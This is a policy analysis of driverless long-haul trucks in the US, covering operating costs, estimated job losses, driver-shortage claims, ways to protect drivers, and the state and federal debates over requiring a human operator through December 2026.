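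The limits matter less on shorter routes. The 240-mile drive from Dallas to Houston takes four hours at the same speed, so a driver can make the round trip in one shift. A driverless truck saves no time on that trip, but it can set off again while the driver would be at home asleep.

ATRI's yearly cost study (2026) found that running a truck cost an average of $2.336 per mile in 2025, the highest figure in the study's history. Of that, companies spent $0.818 on the driver's wages and $0.210 on benefits, according to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025*. Together, wages and benefits came to $1.028 per mile, or 44 percent of the total.

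*Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025) summarises a DOT-sponsored model that assumed an automated driving system would add $100,000 to the price of a truck at first and $50,000 eventually, and that a truck would last nine years. ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) found that the average truck covered 85,991 miles in 2025. At that mileage, $100,000 spread over nine years comes to about 13 cents a mile, or $129 for the trip.

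| Who is aboard | Time before fuel stops | Person in the cab | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck with one driver | 27.2 hours | $1,028 | $1,308 | $2,336 |
| Automated truck with one safety driver | 27.2 hours | $1,028 | $1,437 | $2,465 |
| Automated truck with one person who may sleep | 16.7 hours | $1,028 | $1,437 | $2,465 |
| Automated truck with nobody aboard | 16.7 hours | $0 | $1,437 | $1,437 |

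The table assumes that anyone aboard earns an ordinary driver's pay. It leaves out the cost of remote assistants, roadside crews and the developer's fee, and any savings on fuel, insurance and equipment. The truck with no one aboard is about $900 cheaper than the ordinary one, so a company could spend up to that much on support and fees before the ordinary truck became cheaper.

With a safety driver, the company pays for both the person and the machine. In the DOT model, automated trucks use 5.2 percent less fuel, which would save $25 on this trip. ATRI put average insurance premiums at 10.6 cents a mile in 2025, or $106 for the trip. Even if automation made insurance free, the automated truck would cost only about $2 less than the ordinary one. If the equipment cost $50,000, premiums would have to fall by about two-fifths for the company to break even. A permanent safety-driver requirement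 would remove most of the commercial reason to buy a Level 4 truck, at least until the equipment became much cheaper.

Letting the driver sleep while the truck is moving would save time, but the company would still pay the driver's wage. DOT assumed in its model that running trucks around the clock would cut the cost of owning them by 45 percent. ATRI puts the cost of buying or leasing a truck at 28.3 cents a mile, so the saving would be about 13 cents a mile, an eighth of what the driver costs. The saving would be even smaller when freight is scarce, because a company with idle trucks gains little from running the others all night. ATRI found that many trucks were parked in 2025 for lack of loads.

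In a transfer hub network, human drivers take trailers to and from terminals near the highway, and automated trucks carry them between terminals. *Optimizing Freight Operations for Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2021) attributed most of the savings to lower labour costs, but found that flexible scheduling would save money even if automated trucks cost as much per mile as ordinary ones.

*Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2023) assumed that automated miles would be 25 or 40 percent cheaper, and calculated savings of 20 to 37 percent for fleets of 50 to 250 automated trucks. The first 50 saved about $16.9 million a year, or $338,000 each. An ordinary truck costs about $200,000 a year to run, so each automated truck must have done the work of more than one ordinary truck. The model's trucks could drive all night and never had to return home, which would be harder with a person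 aboard. The model also scheduled the trucks by computer, and a real company would lose some of the savings to late trailers and cancelled orders.

An observer might earn less than a driver. At the $31.91 an hour that FMCSA used for the apprentice pilot, 16.7 hours would cost $533 instead of $1,028, partly because the per-mile figure also covers time spent waiting and loading. A company that paid an observer by the hour could still save about $370 on the trip before support costs, but largely by paying the worker less.

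### How many driving jobs are at risk

O'Brien counted 3 to 3.5 million truck drivers, but the DOT model covers only the long-haul drivers among about 1.8 million who drive heavy tractor-trailers. In the model, long-haul drivers make up 52 percent of drivers at companies that carry other people's freight, but only 8 percent of drivers at shops, manufacturers and other businesses with their own trucks. That gives about 528,000 long-haul drivers, or 15 percent of O'Brien's higher figure. The percentages come from a 2002 survey, so the true number could be quite different.

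The model assumed that companies could automate at most 81 percent of that work, because border crossings, hazardous materials and very valuable loads would still need a person. That limit reduces the number of jobs at risk to about 430,000. An earlier study by Steve Viscelli, which the DOT presentation cites, concluded that automation would at first endanger a few hundred thousand trucking jobs, not millions.

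Weather could reduce the number further for some years. Researchers at Michigan and Carnegie Mellon used federal shipment data to estimate how many hours of long-haul work automated trucks could take over. The University of Michigan reported that the trucks could take over about 10 percent of the hours if they could operate only in Sun Belt states such as Texas, Arizona and Florida, and up to 94 percent if they could handle all weather across the continental United States. Axios' *Automation could send long-haul truckers driving into the sunset* (2022) explains that the researchers counted hours because many truckers work for themselves.

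Applying those percentages to 528,000 drivers gives about 53,000 and 497,000 jobs. The conversion is rough because the two studies define long-haul work differently. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the next few years, because companies were still running driverless trucks mainly in the Southwest in late 2026. O'Brien's number was at least six times too high as an estimate of jobs at risk from highway automation, though half a million jobs would still be a very large loss.

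### Whether drivers would be laid off

A company can eliminate a job without laying anyone off by not replacing a driver who leaves. Taylor and Waschik (2022), in *Evaluating the impact of automation in long-haul trucking using USAGE-Hwy*, studied automation with the same model DOT used, which simulates the whole economy. When automation makes trucking cheaper, other industries change their prices and hiring, households change what they buy, and growing industries draw workers and money from others.

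The DOT analysis considered three speeds of adoption, in which automated trucks would make up 19, 48 or 75 percent of new truck purchases ten years after going on sale. About 10.5 percent of heavy-truck drivers leave the occupation each year. At that rate, about 55,000 of the 528,000 long-haul drivers would leave annually. At the slow and medium speeds, companies could shrink their workforce through these departures, without layoffs. At the fast speed, they would lay off drivers during a five-year period, with a peak of 11,000 layoffs in one year.

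This is a better argument for Spear's side than a driver shortage, because it holds even if there is no shortage. Current production is well within the model's limits. If Roush equips 1,000 trucks a year, its target for the end of 2026, and each replaces three drivers, the 3,000 jobs lost would equal about 5 percent of the long-haul drivers who leave each year anyway.

However, 10.5 percent is a national average. If automation spread quickly on a few routes in Texas, drivers there could lose their jobs while companies in Ohio were still hiring. Drivers might also be less willing to quit if they thought they could not come back. And weaker demand for drivers could hold down their pay even without layoffs.

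The model predicted that the country would have 26,400 to 35,100 more jobs on average over the 30 years, and that the average worker would earn $203 to $267 more a year. *Evaluating the impact of autonomous long-haul trucking deployment in the United States* (Silicon Valley Leadership Group, 2021) used the same model and reported a gain of about 2,400 jobs in California under fast adoption. The country had about 140 million jobs in 2016, so even 35,100 more would be a gain of only 0.025 percent. The safer conclusion is that automated trucks would have almost no effect on total employment. But drivers who lost their jobs might be unable to do the new ones, or might have to move to get them.

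The assumptions are also getting old, since the researchers did the work in 2019 and 2020 and some of their data was older still. They did not include any increase in local driving at the ends of automated routes, which would reduce the losses. But a rollout much faster than their fast scenario would cause more layoffs than they predicted.

Nobody appears to have published employment figures from the routes where driverless trucks now run, and any effect so far would be almost impossible to detect. Aurora had reported 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, which is about what three ordinary trucks cover in a year, and somebody was aboard for much of that distance. ATRI reports that long-distance trucking employed fewer people in early 2026 than in 2024, and far fewer than before the pandemic, but weak freight demand is a much more likely cause than a few dozen automated trucks.

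### Whether there is a driver shortage

A shortage of drivers should lead companies to raise pay until more people take the job. Pay in 2025 does not suggest a severe shortage. According to Truckers News' *Driver pay doesn't keep up with inflation; benefits are a leading cost*, driver wages rose by 2.5 percent while prices rose by 2.7 percent, the second year in a row that wages fell behind. These figures, from ATA's own research institute, are awkward for Spear, who had called the shortage a fact.

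The market for drivers looked somewhat tighter in early 2026. ATRI cites Bureau of Labor Statistics data showing that drivers' average weekly pay passed $1,300 for the first time in January and February. Pay then fell in March and April even as employment rose, which is inconsistent with a lasting shortage.

By September, Fong was describing a new shortage and rising pay. He attributed the shortage to a federal crackdown on commercial licences held by foreign nationals and to stricter enforcement of English requirements. Spear's claim may therefore have been closer to the truth in late 2026 than when he made it. But a shortage created by government policy can end when the policy changes or when higher pay attracts new drivers, so it is a poor basis for predictions about the 10 to 15 years he expected full automation to take.

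High turnover helps explain why companies complain of a shortage even when the country has enough drivers. O'Brien, speaking for the Teamsters, mentioned a turnover rate of 150 percent. At that rate, a company with 100 trucks has to hire 150 drivers a year to keep them all moving, so the shortage looks permanent to the company. Yet only about a tenth of drivers leave the occupation in a year, so most of those who quit go to another trucking company. Better pay and conditions would probably keep more of them. This fits the National Academies study that the Teamsters cited against the shortage claim.

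Even if the driver shortage is real, it would offset only part of the job losses from automation. Axios reported a record shortage of 80,000 drivers in 2021, equal to about 15 percent of the long-haul jobs in the DOT model.

### New jobs and what they might pay

Developers often argue that automation will create local driving jobs, because somebody has to take trailers between the highway and the warehouse. Much of this work already exists. Suppose a 1,000-mile trip starts and ends with 25 miles on local roads, where a truck averages 30 miles per hour. The local driving takes 1.7 hours, and the highway driving takes nearly 16. If a driverless truck does the highway part, the company still needs someone for the 1.7 hours of local driving, which the long-haul driver was already doing.

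There would be more local work if trailers had to detour through terminals, or if cheaper trucking led customers to ship more. The Michigan and Carnegie Mellon researchers concluded that this extra work was unlikely to make up for the long-haul hours lost. Local jobs let drivers sleep at home, which many might prefer, but some drivers the researchers interviewed were reluctant to switch.

Remote assistance would employ far fewer people than driving unless the law limited how many trucks each assistant could watch. Ten trucks running around the clock drive 1,680 hours a week, which would take at least 28 drivers at the federal limit of 60 hours in seven days. If one assistant could watch all ten trucks, four or five people working 40-hour weeks would be enough. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety proposed a limit of one vehicle per remote operator, which would require 42 people on the same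 schedule.

Automated trucks also create jobs at terminals, where technicians inspect the trucks, clean sensors and repair equipment. Some of these jobs would suit a former driver who knows what a failing brake looks and smells like, but others need training in electronics.

The evidence on what the new jobs pay is poor. To match the long-distance wages of early 2026, a new job would have to pay about $1,300 a week, or $67,600 a year. The developer Torc makes the industry's case in *Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), but three of the seven sources it lists are ATA publications on the driver shortage or the growth of freight, and another is DOT's model. None of these four could show what remote assistants or terminal workers earn. Developers could easily publish how many people they employ in each job, where those people work and what they earn.

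### Why safety and employment call for different rules

A requirement meant to improve safety should put a trained, alert person at the controls, limit their hours, check that they are watching the road, and end once the evidence shows that the truck is at least as safe without them. The driver's alertness matters little if the aim is to protect employment, in which case the requirement should cover as many trucks as possible and last for a long time.

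If the Teamsters won a requirement for a human in the cab by arguing for safety, a good safety record for automated trucks could end it just as the fleets became large enough to threaten many jobs. A requirement written to protect jobs would avoid this, but it might keep observers in trucks long after they stopped improving safety. At ATRI's average cost and mileage, each of those jobs would cost about $88,000 a year, which companies would try to pass on to their customers.

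A jobs rule could also make the roads more dangerous. In the DOT model, long-haul crashes that involved only one vehicle and were the truck driver's fault caused 155 deaths and 17,000 injuries a year. A rule that discouraged companies from buying automated trucks would lead to more deaths if the trucks prevented most of these crashes, but it would save lives if they turned out to be more dangerous than human drivers. Congress needs evidence about crashes, not jobs, to know which is true.

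Protecting jobs is still a reasonable aim. Long-haul driving offers a fairly good income to people without a college degree, and drivers would bear most of the losses from automation while the savings went to trucking companies, developers and shoppers. But if Congress wants to protect drivers' incomes, it can compare a human-operator requirement with more direct ways to protect them.

### Other ways to protect drivers

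Congress could charge driverless trucks a fee and use the money to compensate drivers. If each new driverless truck displaced two drivers, and each driver received a year's pay ($67,600), the payments would cost about 17.5 cents a mile over the roughly 774,000 miles an ordinary truck covers in nine years. That is about a sixth of what a company saves by not having a driver aboard, so companies would still have good reason to buy the trucks. But it would be difficult to decide who had lost work because of automation and who had lost it because a factory closed or a customer switched to rail.

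Retraining a driver costs less than keeping one in the cab permanently, but it helps only if suitable work is available afterwards. A 58-year-old driver may not want to spend a year learning to repair sensors, and the nearest repair shop may be 300 miles away. In its 2026 strategy, DOT promises to work with industry and the public sector on changes to the workforce, but Lockridge notes that the strategy contains few details. A serious programme would need to start before the layoffs and pay drivers while they trained.

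Collective bargaining can tailor worker protections to a particular workplace, as in the East Coast port agreement that O'Brien praised. A similar agreement in trucking might guarantee current drivers a job until retirement, give them first claim on terminal work, or give them a share of the savings from automation. The company could then take people out of the cab and keep employing them.

A union contract protects only the workers it covers. Owner-operators generally cannot bargain collectively, because the law treats them as independent businesses. O'Brien complained that companies use contractors in ways that deny workers this right, and the Teamsters told Congress that employers drag out negotiations at newly organised companies. The union supports the Faster Labor Contracts Act, which would require employers to start bargaining with a new union within ten days. Even if the act passed,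 many of the drivers most exposed to automation would have no contract when automated trucks arrived.

Phased introduction would protect drivers whether or not they had a union. For instance, Congress could let the number of driverless trucks grow only as fast as long-haul drivers left the occupation. With 55,000 drivers leaving each year and each truck replacing three, companies could add about 18,000 trucks a year, far more than they were building in 2026. The cap would therefore slow companies only if adoption became fast enough to cause layoffs. Congress would probably also need regional limits, because a national cap would do little for drivers in Texas if most of the new trucks went there.

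## State laws and bills in Congress on requiring a driver

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on who must ride in an automated truck. Several state legislatures had tried to set rules for their own roads, but their bills use the phrase "human operator" for quite different jobs.

### How legislators write the requirement

The main texts since 2023 differ in which vehicles they cover and what they ask of the person aboard.

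| Measure | Vehicles covered | Person required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bills, 2023 and 2024 | Autonomous vehicles above about 10,000 pounds | Human safety operator, physically present | Governor vetoed both |
| Colorado bill, 2025 | Automated commercial trucks | Holder of a commercial licence, to monitor and step in; in the driver's seat with hazardous materials | Governor vetoed it |
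| Texas HB 4402, 2025 | Any commercial vehicle with its ADS on | Human operator, physically present | Did not become law |
| Minnesota HF3810, 2026 | Commercial vehicles, with no weight threshold | Properly licensed operator in the driver's seat | In committee in April 2026 |
| Alabama SB222, 2026 | Trucks whose oversized or overweight load needs a permit | Human driver aboard | Passed the Senate; before the House in April 2026 |
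| California motor vehicle rules, 2026 | Trucks of 10,001 pounds or more | Safety driver at the wheel in the first stage of testing | In force |
| BUILD America 250 Act, 2026 | Level 3 trucks; automated vehicles carrying placarded hazardous materials or mainly children | Fallback driver in the driver's seat at Level 3; otherwise a human operator aboard | House committee approved it |

The California bills covered trucks heavy enough to count as commercial vehicles under federal law. A second Colorado bill, in 2026, would have banned self-driving trucks over 26,000 pounds from the state's highways. That is the weight above which a driver generally needs a commercial licence. The California bills would therefore have required a person in a 20,000-pound delivery truck, which the Colorado ban did not cover. *Autonomous trucks spark state-by-state fight over safety and jobs* (2026), an article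 in OOIDA's magazine Land Line, describes the bills in Colorado, Minnesota and Alabama.

Colorado's 2025 bill gave the person in the cab a safety driver's duties, but required them to sit in the driver's seat only when the truck carried hazardous materials. This is hard to understand, because nobody can correct a truck at highway speed from the passenger seat. Minnesota avoided the problem by requiring a licensed operator at the controls.

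The Texas bill described in Overdrive's *Texas legislators float driverless truck ban* (2025) required only that an operator be physically present while the automated driving system was on. Land Line reported on an Indiana proposal with nearly the same wording for autonomous tractor-trailers. On its face, this wording would let the operator sleep in the berth. The Indiana proposal also applied only to trucks carrying goods or passengers, so a company could arguably have tested an empty truck with nobody aboard.

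Few of these drafts gave developers a way to earn an exemption from the requirement. Another Minnesota bill, HF4216, would have kept automated trucks off the road until an advisory board had studied their risks, and would still have required an operator ready to take over. A study gives legislators a chance to change the law, but it doesn't give developers specific criteria to meet, as a published safety standard would.

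### California's two vetoes

Assembly member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry wrote both California bills. According to CCJ's *California lawmaker makes third attempt to limit driverless truck operations in state* (2025), each passed both houses before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The 2024 bill, AB 2286, began as a copy of the first.

Pluribus News' *Autonomous vehicle push hits speed bump in several states* reports that more than 40 companies and business organisations opposed a California bill to require a driver in autonomous trucks. Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA), told legislators that the bill would in effect ban autonomous trucks permanently, with "no articulated path" to approval. Aguiar-Curry answered that her bill explicitly allowed testing and deployment with a safety operator. Land Line's *Rules on autonomous trucks a trending topic at statehouses*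 quotes her as saying that, by the industry's logic, its own side supported "a ban on humans in trucks".

She was right that companies could have kept testing and hauling freight. But an automated truck with a permanent safety driver costs about as much to run as an ordinary truck, or more, so the bill would have banned the product the companies hoped to sell. Farrah's complaint about the missing path was stronger, and it did not depend on whether driverless trucks were ready.

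Newsom's 2023 veto message objected to the legislature deciding the matter, and did not argue that the trucks were safe without an operator. A 2012 law already let the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulate autonomous vehicles, and he wrote that it gave "sufficient authority to create the appropriate regulatory framework", according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks restriction introduced in multiple statehouses*. In 2023 that framework was still mostly a promise for trucks, because the DMV's rules barred heavy autonomous vehicles altogether. The department had published a draft by the time of the second veto.

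Aguiar-Curry tried again in 2025 with a bill that applied to commercial deliveries to homes and businesses rather than to trucks above a given weight. It had not become law when the DMV finished its rules.

### California's permit stages

The DMV adopted those rules on 28 April 2026. They lifted the ban on heavy autonomous vehicles and set out the kind of path that Farrah had found missing. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer has to move through three stages:

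1. It tests its trucks with a safety driver for 500,000 miles.
2. It tests them without a driver for another 500,000 miles.
3. It applies for a deployment permit, which allows commercial service.

The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case covering the truck's hardware, its software and how the company will operate it. Only 100,000 miles in each stage have to be driven in California, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Aurora's trucks each drove at a rate of about 59,000 miles a year under their first federal waiver. At that rate, five trucks could drive the California miles for one stage in about four months.

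The rules therefore require a human operator until the company has met set conditions, much as supervision ended for an apprentice in the federal pilot, but the conditions are modest. Ordinary trucks would average less than one crash of any kind in 500,000 miles. By the 3/n rule, a system that crashed nearly three and a half times as often would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing a stage without a crash. Results from the first stage also reflect the combined performance of the safety driver and the machine. The mileage can expose a plainly bad system, but the DMV will have to rely on the safety case and reports of individual failures to tell a good system from a mediocre one.

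California's 2018 rules set these conditions for test drivers:

- training on how to operate the vehicle;
- three years' driving experience;
- no more than one point on their licence;
- no drink-driving offence in the past ten years;
- no responsibility for a collision that killed or seriously injured someone.

The experienced driver in the apprentice pilot needed five years' experience but only two years with a clean record. The DMV requires heavy autonomous vehicles to comply with the federal rules for commercial drivers, so a test driver in a heavy truck must also meet them. None of these conditions measures whether someone can keep watching the road through hours of inactivity, which the driver in the Tempe crash failed to do.

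Some loads will need an ordinary driver for the foreseeable future because the DMV still bars autonomous trucks from household removals and from carrying hazardous materials, bulk liquids and oversized loads. It also restricts driverless trucks to specified routes and allows them on local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less only where the road is part of a direct route between places such as warehouses, terminals and fuelling stations.

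Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also cut a company's fleet, restrict its hours or roads, or order a test driver or other staff back into the vehicle. This last power lets the DMV require human operators at one company after a run of failures, without imposing the same requirement on competitors whose trucks are performing well, as a statute covering every truck would.

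Companies must now report their total mileage along with crashes, hard braking and trucks stuck in traffic lanes, so the DMV can calculate rates. But the DMV may learn less about takeovers, because companies no longer file the old disengagement reports, which covered every time a test driver had to take over for safety. They instead report takeovers that respond to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction. If a truck in working order misjudges a merge and the safety driver takes over, a company might conclude that nothing malfunctioned and leave the takeover out of its reports. The DMV needs to know about such events before it allows trucks to run without a safety driver.

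### The first permits and the Teamsters' lawsuit

Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August 2026. Popa reports that Kodiak was already running a handful of trucks by mid-August, mostly around its office in Mountain View. Every truck must have a safety driver at the wheel, so the new rules had not yet removed any driver from a cab in California.

Teamsters California sued anyway, filing a petition in Alameda County Superior Court on 5 August. The union argued that the DMV had avoided its duty to study and publish the rules' economic impact and had not properly weighed the danger to other road users. According to Missoula Current, it wants the judge to set aside the amended regulations, forbid the DMV from enforcing them, and declare them "major", which would require the state to carry out an impact assessment.

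In California a regulation is major if its expected economic impact exceeds $50 million in a year. A driver costs about $88,000 a year at the industry's average rates, so the rules would exceed that threshold once companies were saving the cost of roughly 570 drivers. A handful of test trucks would save far less than that, but full commercial service on the state's freeways could easily save more. The case may depend on which of these the DMV should have estimated.

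The union also accuses the DMV of rushing, which is hard to accept because the department published its first draft in August 2024, made its formal proposal in April 2025 and revised the text twice before adopting it. But the union could still win the case, because taking 20 months does not excuse an agency from a study the law requires.

No ruling on the petition appears to have come by early December 2026. A successful petition would probably only delay driverless trucks, because the DMV could complete the assessment and adopt similar rules again. The delay might still matter because a new governor takes office in January 2027. Teamsters (2026) reported during the campaign that one candidate, Xavier Becerra, had promised to reverse the rules if elected.

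The same press release cites a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a safety operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. A 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which the Assembly committee quotes, found that 85 percent of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks, but 61 percent said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Some people who support requiring an operator may really want somebody to check that the trucks are safe.

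### States that allow driverless trucks

Texas has allowed vehicles to drive themselves with no human aboard since 2017. A 2025 law also requires companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially. The state bases its decision largely on the companies' own statements that the vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure. Arizona's governor permitted driverless operation by executive order in 2018, and the legislature made it law in 2021. Neither state requires a truck to complete a set number of miles with a safety driver before running without one.

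South Dakota created a framework for trucks without an operator in 2024, according to Land Line's *Autonomous truck rules under review in six statehouses* (2025). Arkansas and Mississippi made a smaller change in 2023, allowing platoons to run with no driver in the vehicles behind the leader. Kentucky's platooning law, by contrast, required a person behind the wheel of a following truck.

Missouri's House approved a bill in 2026 that would have allowed driverless trucks in the state and stopped cities from banning or regulating them. The head of the state's AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, objected to the bill's definition of "driver". A law that defines the automated system as the driver lets companies run trucks without a licensed person, even if it never mentions a human-operator requirement, because the system then satisfies existing rules that a truck must have a driver.

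*Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, released by Congressman Vince Fong's office in May 2026, has the broadest recent count, reporting that 35 states allow some testing or deployment of autonomous trucks. Fong, a California Republican, sponsors a bill to open every state to driverless trucks, so he has an interest in showing both that many states allow them and that the rest are a problem. The figure combines states where a truck may run with no one in the cab and states that only permit tests. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes California as having been the only state to prohibit large self-driving vehicles, so most of the other states outside the 35 probably have no law on the subject, which leaves companies to judge the risk of running there.

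Unions have been better at stopping permissive bills than at passing restrictive ones. Williams (2026) reported in *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* that by May 2026, groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO had blocked proposals favorable to autonomous vehicle developers in at least eight states that year, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. Over the same period, the Colorado ban failed in the state House. Its supporters had meant to put it to the voters so that Governor Jared Polis could not veto it. He had vetoed the 2025 bill because it might slow technology that improved road safety.

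The dispute does not closely follow party lines. Newsom and Polis, both Democrats, vetoed the operator bills, while Republicans sponsored the Indiana and Alabama proposals. Alabama's transportation department asked for that state's bill, saying that very large loads need trained drivers. Such loads are harder to steer and can do more damage in an accident. A requirement limited to them seems to attract less opposition, and few companies are trying to automate that work.

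### Bills in Congress

The *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (Fong, 2025) is the most direct attempt to settle the matter nationally. The bill is dated 22 July 2025, the day O'Brien asked the Senate to require human operators. It would allow Level 4 and Level 5 trucks to run in interstate commerce without a human driver, either aboard or remote. The section's title refers to pre-empting state laws that require a human occupant, but the operative text doesn't mention state law. A company would have to argue that a state could not forbid what Congress had expressly allowed. Given the title, that argument would probably succeed, though an explicit override would have been safer.

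The bill would also forbid DOT from issuing rules that "unduly" burden companies running automated trucks or discriminate against those trucks. If a driverless system later began to fail in some new way, DOT might have to show that an order to put safety drivers back was not an undue burden. With good crash data it could probably do so, but the wording would make a lawsuit more likely just when the agency needed to act quickly.

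The House transportation committee took a more cautious approach in the BUILD America 250 Act, the five-year, $580 billion highway bill it approved by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) summarises the bill's provisions on automated trucks, although only the committee, not the full House, had passed it.

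DOT would have two years to write a safety standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as those with a human driver. Manufacturers would certify their own trucks, as they already do under other federal vehicle standards. They would not first need a permit from an agency, as they do in California. Existing federal standards set repeatable tests, such as one for stopping distance, whereas engineers may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) raises the question of how regulators would judge a safety case.

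The bill would require a person in the driver's seat of every Level 3 truck, ready to take over. At any level of automation, it would also require a person aboard vehicles that mainly carry children, such as school buses, and trucks whose hazardous cargo requires warning placards. For school buses and hazardous loads, the summaries mention only that a human operator must be physically present.

García (2026) offered an amendment that would have inserted the words "properly qualified and licensed to operate the vehicle" after "operator". Without those words, a company might have argued that any adult could serve as the operator. The amendment would also have extended the onboard operator requirement to public transport and long-distance coaches for a limited period. The committee seems not to have accepted the extension, because neither law firm's account of the approved bill mentions an onboard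 operator for public transport or coaches.

Sidley points out that if a driverless truck must already be at least as safe as a human-driven one, banning it from carrying chemicals could make those trips more dangerous. This objection is strong if the person is there to drive. But an operator on a chemical truck can also tell firefighters what is leaking and keep people away until they arrive, so the rule has a purpose even when the ADS drives better than the operator would.

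The bill is stricter than California's rules on people who work with automated trucks from outside the cab. Remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers of driverless trucks would have to work in the United States, while California's DMV has told the Assembly committee that it accepts a foreign driving licence. Time spent monitoring an automated truck would count as driving time under the hours-of-service rules, which would settle part of a question FMCSA left open in 2019. An 18-member committee that included unions would advise DOT on further rules, including how many trucks one remote worker could safely look after. That number would affect jobs and costs almost as much as a rule on whether trucks need a driver in the cab.

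Under the bill, the manufacturer of a Level 4 or Level 5 truck would owe other road users the duties a human driver normally owes them. Someone hurt by a driverless truck would then know whom to sue. Without such a rule, the manufacturer, the trucking company and the software supplier might each blame the others.

### The Senate and the position in December 2026

Much depends on Senator Cruz's committee, which covers vehicle safety. At the hearing on 9 June 2026, Cruz said he hoped the Senate's highway bill would include "an AV title", a part on autonomous vehicles. According to the Miami Herald's *Transportation safety technology drawing interest in Congress* (2026), he said there had been early discussions about limiting it to cars, but that he had heard the Teamsters wanted trucks included. Cole Scandaglia, the union's witness, agreed.

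The Teamsters wanted trucks left out of federal legislation in 2017, before companies began running them with no one in the cab. A bill that covers trucks gives the union a chance to get an operator requirement into law, but it could also override the state laws the union is fighting for.

In February 2026, OOIDA wrote to the committee that cars and trucks raise different safety problems and that Congress should regulate them "on separate paths", according to Land Line's *Senate committee stresses need for autonomous framework* (2026). Congress could do this without separate bills by passing one title with different rules for an 80,000-pound truck and a robotaxi.

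Senators also disagreed about whether to put these rules in the highway bill. Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing* reports that in February Cruz favoured doing so and Cantwell did not. The committee had not released a highway bill by the June hearing, and no Senate text on automated trucks appears to have followed.

The 2021 highway law expired on 30 September 2026, and Congress appears not to have passed a replacement by early December. In late July, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed the May committee vote as the House bill's last action. When a highway law expires, Congress usually extends the old programmes for a few months at a time. Such an extension would continue road funding but would not normally include a new framework for automated trucks.

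Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then must be reintroduced. The House provisions could well return, since only two members of either party voted against the bill in committee and its sponsors include Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat. The Senate is harder to predict. Cruz will lose his chairmanship, and Peters, the Democrat who had long promoted automated vehicles, is leaving the Senate. Cantwell, next in line to lead the committee, has stressed the Teamsters' worries about jobs and safety groups' worries about pre-emption. A Senate bill written under her would probably leave more power with the states than one written under Cruz, but it would still need President Trump's signature.

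### Who should decide

A load from Dallas to Los Angeles travels about 1,400 miles. A truck could cross Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with nobody aboard, but under California's test permits it would need a safety driver for roughly the last 230 miles. At average rates, a driver for that stretch costs about $240, compared with more than $1,400 for the whole trip, so a state that requires a driver at the end of a route removes only part of the saving. But the company also needs a terminal near the border and a qualified person waiting there whenever a truck arrives. If the state is in the middle of a route, the company needs two terminals or has to pay for the person's journey back.

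This is a good practical argument for a single interstate standard, but a national rule requiring an operator would also remove the need to stop at the state line.

The Teamsters reply that there is no federal standard for how well an ADS must drive, so overriding state laws now would remove the only rules that can keep an unproven truck from running with no one in the cab. At a February hearing, Cantwell said NHTSA had lost a quarter of its staff in a year. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, doubted at the same hearing whether NHTSA and FMCSA could handle the extra work, and thought it short-sighted to displace state and local governments. These are strong arguments for keeping state power until a federal standard is working, but they would be much weaker afterwards, because a truck that had met a demanding national test would be just as safe on either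 side of a state line.

Williams quotes a Teamsters spokesperson who went further, demanding "a right for local communities to determine their own regulations". Rules that changed at every city boundary would be far harder to follow than 50 state laws. Cities know things a federal agency does not, such as which junctions jam or where children cross, but they can use that knowledge to set truck routes without deciding whether someone must be in the cab.

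Neither side has consistently favoured one level of government. AVIA asked California's legislators to leave trucks to the state DMV, but it supports national standards in Congress. The Teamsters defend the states' right to regulate but are suing a state over its regulations. Each side prefers whichever body is most likely to agree with it, so their arguments about federalism deserve some scepticism.

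The 1966 vehicle safety law, which stops states from contradicting NHTSA's standards, covers how a manufacturer designs a truck, not how a company operates it. A human-operator requirement appears to regulate operation, because the same truck complies only when someone is in it. The distinction would be less clear if a manufacturer built a truck with no cab. A state that required an operator would then be banning the design, and the manufacturer could argue that regulating design was NHTSA's job. California's rules already regulate equipment by requiring a two-way voice link for emergency crews. That causes no conflict while NHTSA has no standard on the subject, but it might if the agency wrote one.

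For rules about operation, the relevant law is section 31141 of title 49 of the US Code. DOT, acting through FMCSA, can override a state's truck-safety rule that goes further than a federal regulation if the state rule:

- has no safety benefit;
- is incompatible with the federal regulation;
- or would put an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce.

The BUILD America 250 Act would make clear that this power covers automated trucks. AVIA's general counsel told Trucking Dive that the federal rules could then pre-empt conflicting state laws, and Fong's office describes a federal framework "over" state laws requiring drivers. Sidley calls the pre-emption narrow, and the details of section 31141 support that view. A company cannot use the section to challenge a state law in court, so it would have to persuade FMCSA to open a proceeding.

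FMCSA would also need a federal regulation to compare with the state's. The new safety standard might not exist for two years, so a state could probably enforce an operator law in the meantime. After that, the state could defend its law by pointing to the safety driver who kept TuSimple's truck from a worse crash, and FMCSA would have difficulty proving that the law had "no safety benefit." FMCSA would have a better chance arguing that the law burdens commerce, because a company could show what it spent on drivers and border terminals.

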